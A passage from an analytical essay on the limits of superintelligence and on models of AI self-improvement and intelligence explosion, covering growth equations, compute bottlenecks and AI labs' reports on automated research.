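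- No engine can run forever without a source of energy, or turn all the heat it takes in into useful work.
- Nobody can know a particle's exact position and exact momentum at the same time.
- No program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.
- Some calculations need a minimum number of steps, as the result on matrix multiplication shows.

The October release added another limit in logic. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no method can tell, for every equation built by adding and multiplying whole numbers and unknowns, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. According to Leech and colleagues, one of OpenAI's papers shows that no method can do this when solutions can be fractions either, which had long been an open question.

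The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen draws a much stronger conclusion from the number of possible outcomes. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026), he argues that no physical computer could evaluate every way the many interacting factors in a real decision might turn out. The arithmetic supports him. A decision with 100 yes-or-no factors has about 10^30 combinations, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need 40,000 years. Heylighen thinks this undermines the fear that a superintelligence would seek power to achieve a fixed goal, because it couldn't calculate what best served the goal.

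But people can't consider every combination either, and they still make plans that work. An AI only needs to find better plans than its rivals. There are too many possible outcomes for any planner to consider them all, but an AI could still overlook less than we do.

These limits rule out omnipotence but, as the DeepMind report argues, they settle little about particular feats. No general method can decide which equations have whole-number solutions, yet anyone can check that *y*² = *x*³ − 2 has the solution *x* = 3, *y* = 5. Genewein and colleagues list feats that a superintelligence might or might not manage, including uploading human brains, curing ageing and building Dyson spheres, which would collect most of a star's energy. Curing ageing would break no known law of nature. Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years, so a mammal's body can last far longer than ours does. Whether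 an AI could give people such long lives depends on biology that nobody yet understands, and on trials that could take decades.

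## Whether AI can keep improving its own design

Many doubts about scaling are about AIs whose design stays fixed. Sutton thinks LLMs will stall because they stop learning once they are in use, and Byrnes thinks they lack the core of intelligence. But an AI that could do research might find the missing part and build a successor that has it. It wouldn't need the abilities it was trying to create, just as the people who built AlphaGo couldn't beat it at Go.

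But the flaw could also hinder the research. If LLMs can't form new concepts from raw observations, as the DeepMind report suggests, they may never come up with a design that can. A rat-level system can't do AI research at all, so people would have to improve it a great deal before it could take over the research.

In his argument for an intelligence explosion, Good assumed that each machine would improve the next enough to keep the process going. Later writers tried to work out when that would be true.

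### Returns on reinvested thought

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that the outcome depends on the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability a mind gains by using its present ability to improve itself. Suppose each improvement leads to *k* further improvements of the same size. If *k* is 0.9, the total (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) stays below 10 times the first improvement, but if *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings over a hundred times as much as the first.

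A small difference in *k* can therefore decide whether improvement dies out or grows explosively. Yudkowsky compares this to Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons was about 1.0006 times as large as the last, enough to double the reaction roughly every two minutes.

Yudkowsky thought human evolution suggested high returns from improving brains, because natural selection got from ape-like brains to ours without needing more and more selection pressure for each gain. This is some evidence that brains were easy to improve. But our ancestors weren't redesigning their own brains, so their evolution doesn't show what happens when a mind uses each improvement to help find the next.

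Bostrom's version, in *Superintelligence*, is a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort put into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once an AI does most of its own design work, optimisation power grows with its ability. If recalcitrance grows just as fast, ability rises at a constant rate. If recalcitrance stays the same, ability grows exponentially, and if it falls, ability grows faster than exponentially.

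Bostrom thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, might be low near human level, for example if a single missing insight had been holding a project back. Byrnes expects something similar. But until someone measures how recalcitrance changes, Bostrom's ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance can't be used to predict how fast an AI would improve.

### The growth equation

Researchers who model self-improvement usually combine both effects in one equation:

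rate of improvement = *k* × *A*^*r*

*A* is the AI's ability, and *k* is now a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent *r* determines how much faster the AI improves as its ability grows. Doubling its ability doubles the rate of improvement if *r* is 1, raises it by 41% if *r* is 0.5, and nearly triples it if *r* is 1.5.

To solve the equation, add up the time that each small gain takes, which is the size of the gain divided by *k* × *A*^*r*. With *A* and *k* both starting at 1, the time needed to reach ability *A* is

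- 2(√*A* − 1) if *r* is 0.5
- ln(*A*) if *r* is 1
- 2(1 − 1/√*A*) if *r* is 1.5.

The last of these can never exceed 2, however large *A* becomes.

| Time | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability if *r* = 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 3.80 | 4 | 36 |
| Ability if *r* = 1 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 6.69 | 7.39 | 22,026 |
| Ability if *r* = 1.5 | 4 | 16 | 400 | infinite | – |

When *r* is 1.5, ability takes 1 unit of time to rise from 1 to 4, another half a unit to reach 16 and then a quarter to reach 64. Each fourfold increase takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into 2 units of time. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this literally to happen. An infinite result means the equation must stop describing the real process before the 2 units are up.

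The exponent affects how fast ability rises more than how high it gets. Even at *r* = 0.5, ability reaches a million at about time 2,000 and eventually passes any level, so a ceiling would have to come from something the equation leaves out.

### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

The exponent comes from an equation that economists use for technological progress in general:

rate of improvement = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

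*L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their basic productivity. *λ* is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. If *λ* is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.6 times as fast. *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology advances. Because *A* has an exponent below 1, growth slows if the number of researchers stays fixed.

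AI changes this because it can supply the researchers. If *A* stands for how efficiently an AI runs, doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* is proportional to *A*. Putting this into the equation gives

*r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

Growth therefore accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β*. This means a doubling of research effort has to make AI more than twice as efficient, so that the same chips can run more than twice as many AI researchers. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because *A* measures how many researchers the chips can run, not how clever each one is. He treats it as a rough lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

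In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity was falling in every field they examined. Thorstad's figure of an eighteenfold fall in semiconductors comes from this paper. It means that the effort needed for the same rate of progress doubled about four times. But over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of effort. In the American economy as a whole, productivity rose by less than half a doubling for each doubling of research effort.

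Ideas got harder to find in both the wider economy and semiconductors. Yet returns to research like those in the wider economy would make AI self-improvement slow down, while returns like those in semiconductors would make it accelerate. So showing that ideas are getting harder to find isn't enough to show that self-improvement would slow down. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares the estimates and finds that those for AI software fall between the two.

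| Field | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research effort | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the range for language models lies wholly above 1. A modest difference in the ratio has large effects over time. Suppose *λ* is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If *β* is 0.5, which gives a ratio of 1.2, the tenth doubling takes about six months. If *β* is 0.72, which gives the chess figure of 0.83, the tenth takes more than two years.

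### How long each cycle takes

In the usual equation, ability rises continuously. Real systems improve in cycles, because an AI must design, train and test a successor before it can start work. Ord showed in August 2026 that the length of these cycles largely determines how explosive the process can be.

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described the extreme case in 1985. Suppose computer speeds double every two years, and AI takes over the research behind the doubling. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the fourth takes three. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into four years.

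If no cycle can take less than three months, ability stays finite on every date, because only a finite number of cycles fit before it. This is true even if each successor's ability is the square of its predecessor's. Starting from 2, ability would then go to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in the first year, which is far faster than exponential growth. Most earlier models had treated growth faster than exponential as if it always led to infinity.

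Ord proves that ability becomes infinite by a fixed date only if infinitely many cycles of improvement fit into a finite time and their gains add up without limit. Gains can add up without limit even if each is smaller than the last, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These gains would be enough if every cycle took half as long as the one before, but no finite gains would be enough if every cycle took at least a day.

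The time each cycle of improvement takes probably can't shrink to zero. Ord estimates that developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but such rewrites alone would probably soon stop helping. He therefore finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI shortened the cycles, settle into much faster exponential growth, and finally level off.

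This is little comfort to anyone worried about losing control of AI. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, without any further acceleration, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

He also shows that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from measurements over a limited period. If an AI's ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the next, many models would imply that it would become infinite by a certain date. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten points, ability would grow roughly as e^(0.05*t*²), where *t* is in months, which is finite at every date. The outcome depends on what happens at levels of ability that no system has reached. Measurements are still evidence, especially if they show how quickly cycles are getting shorter, but they are rough, and small differences near the threshold can greatly change the outcome.

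### Where the process would stop

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that could end an intelligence explosion:

- *Intelligence itself.* The best possible reasoner would still need experiments and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead.
- *Resources.* The solar system has one star, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- *Hardware.* The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
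- *Algorithms.* The best possible neural network may use its compute much less well than some other kind of system.
- *Training data.* Nobody has written down much of what people know, and an AI might not be able to collect it during the explosion.
- *The starting AI.* Its own limitations may stop the climb before it reaches any of the others.

Self-improvement could remove the limits on hardware and algorithms if the AI invented a new kind of chip or learning method. But many small improvements to a neural network might only lead to the best possible neural network. To escape a flawed design, the AI would have to look for alternatives that start out worse than its current system, as deep learning once was compared with other methods. Redesign alone also wouldn't supply missing data or the energy of another star.

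The lowest limit on self-improvement could be far above human level or not much above it. Ord warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would end in perfect rationality. The level at which it stops may also depend on which AI started it.

### Whether experiments hold researchers back

A million AI researchers might have more ideas than they could test, because testing a new training method takes compute. How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists describe with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If *σ* is above 1, more researchers can largely make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually stops extra researchers from helping.

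In this example, compute stays at 1 unit and both inputs have equal weight in a standard formula:

| Number of researchers | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort if *σ* = 2 | 1 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |
| Research effort if *σ* = 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 |

In the lower row, no number of researchers can even double the output.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated *σ* from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covered one company in one year. They measured how much more compute per employee the companies used as computing got cheaper relative to wages. A large shift towards compute suggests that the companies could easily replace employees with compute, or the reverse.

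Their first model uses total research compute and gives a *σ* of 2.58. Their second uses the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, and gives −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two models disagree because they use different prices for compute. The first uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell a lot. The second uses the price of a full-size experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest models grew faster than compute got cheaper. Companies were spending a larger share of their money on compute. In the first model, this suggests they could substitute compute for labour, since they bought more of it as it got cheaper. In the second, it suggests they couldn't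 do without experiments, because they kept paying for them as the price rose.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. The assumption especially weakens the second model, because it fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance.

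It may matter more how small an experiment can be and still give a reliable answer. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from far smaller models, but the training methods that Khatri and colleagues tested didn't always keep their lead at larger scale. If AI became better than people at telling which small results would hold up, the same amount of compute would support a larger number of useful experiments. Compute would then limit progress less, even if the second model describes the past accurately.

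A shortage of compute, like the bottlenecks Thorstad describes, is more likely to slow self-improvement than to limit it permanently, because the world keeps building more chips.

### More researchers and better ones

In the equation behind the labour explosion, many weak researchers equal one strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His October 2026 paper therefore separates progress in capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of that work AI can do per unit of compute.

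For AI to keep improving its own design, its efficiency and the range of research tasks it can do must both improve fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that people still have to do eventually hold up research. If it only learns to do more tasks, the same chips have to cover more work, and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

For each kind of progress, Tadepalli calculates a return that must be above 1 for growth to keep accelerating on fixed hardware. Each year, efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold, while staff numbers at AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of these growth rates on a logarithmic scale is 0.92/0.86, which gives a return of 1.07 for efficiency. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. If people were doing 20% of the work, one doubling would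 leave them with 8%. After allowing for the part of this progress that came from more computing power, he gets a return of 3.45.

To allow for uncertainty, he chose each input at random from a range of plausible values, 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns high enough | 49% |
| Only capability high enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency high enough | 7% |
| Neither high enough | 7% |

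Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The estimates he cites for the yearly gain in efficiency range from 9% to more than threefold. The lowest counts only improvements that help small models as much as large ones. Most past gains helped large models more, and if they depended on models getting larger, efficiency could improve much more slowly once hardware stopped growing. The capability estimate is probably too high, because METR's tasks have clear goals and leave out much of the judgement that research needs. The paper also omits the compute needed for experiments.

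A more basic gap, when it comes to superintelligence, is that capability in this model means doing tasks that people can already do. An AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient, so the model doesn't cover an intelligence explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

### What AI labs report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI increased their output about fourfold. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and because people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

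METR (2026) applied several standard economic models to the code figures and found that coding agents alone would still have more than doubled a researcher's output, provided the code was as good as before. For example, if coding and other work matter equally and their effects multiply, writing eight times as much code with no change in other work multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday by mid-August. The company believes it now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to step in at least once.

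Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work at Anthropic. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and helped with nothing else, research would go only a third faster. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that the gain depends on AI's share of the tasks, its productivity, and the strength of bottlenecks. Code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

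The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one.

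When METR included models from all developers, the benchmark trend had sped up by a factor of only 1.4. One possible explanation is that earlier figures understated how good Anthropic's models were. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

However, the company's own estimate was similar. Its public report in August described the acceleration as "not yet" a factor of 2, but Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

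### Cheaper labour or rising ability

Lines of code and agent workdays measure labour, and would rise even if AI only did more of what engineers already knew how to do. METR's estimate is about the models this labour produces, which seem to be improving faster than before. Cheaper research labour is therefore already helping to make models more capable, at least on tasks with clear goals.

AI could speed up research without making it keep accelerating. If AI doubled the speed of research once and never increased it again, ten years of progress would take five. To show that each improvement was speeding up the next, researchers would need to find that the pace kept rising after subtracting the effect of new chips and staff. Comparing two periods at one company can't establish that.

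Claude is very good at improving something when a person has set the goal, but there is less evidence that AI can replace a flawed design. Anthropic regularly asks new models to speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gain in ability is real, but how large it looks depends on how inefficient the original program was.

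Claude can also plan experiments. In one project, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. After 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 in compute, they had closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed 23% of it in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

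Finding a new design depends most on choosing what to work on, which is where AI still seems weakest. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the work had turned out, rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

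Anthropic argues that this may not matter much, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That is a good argument for expecting faster progress with the current design. But if LLMs have a flaw that only a new design can fix, AI will need the kind of idea that Anthropic says has arrived only once every few years.
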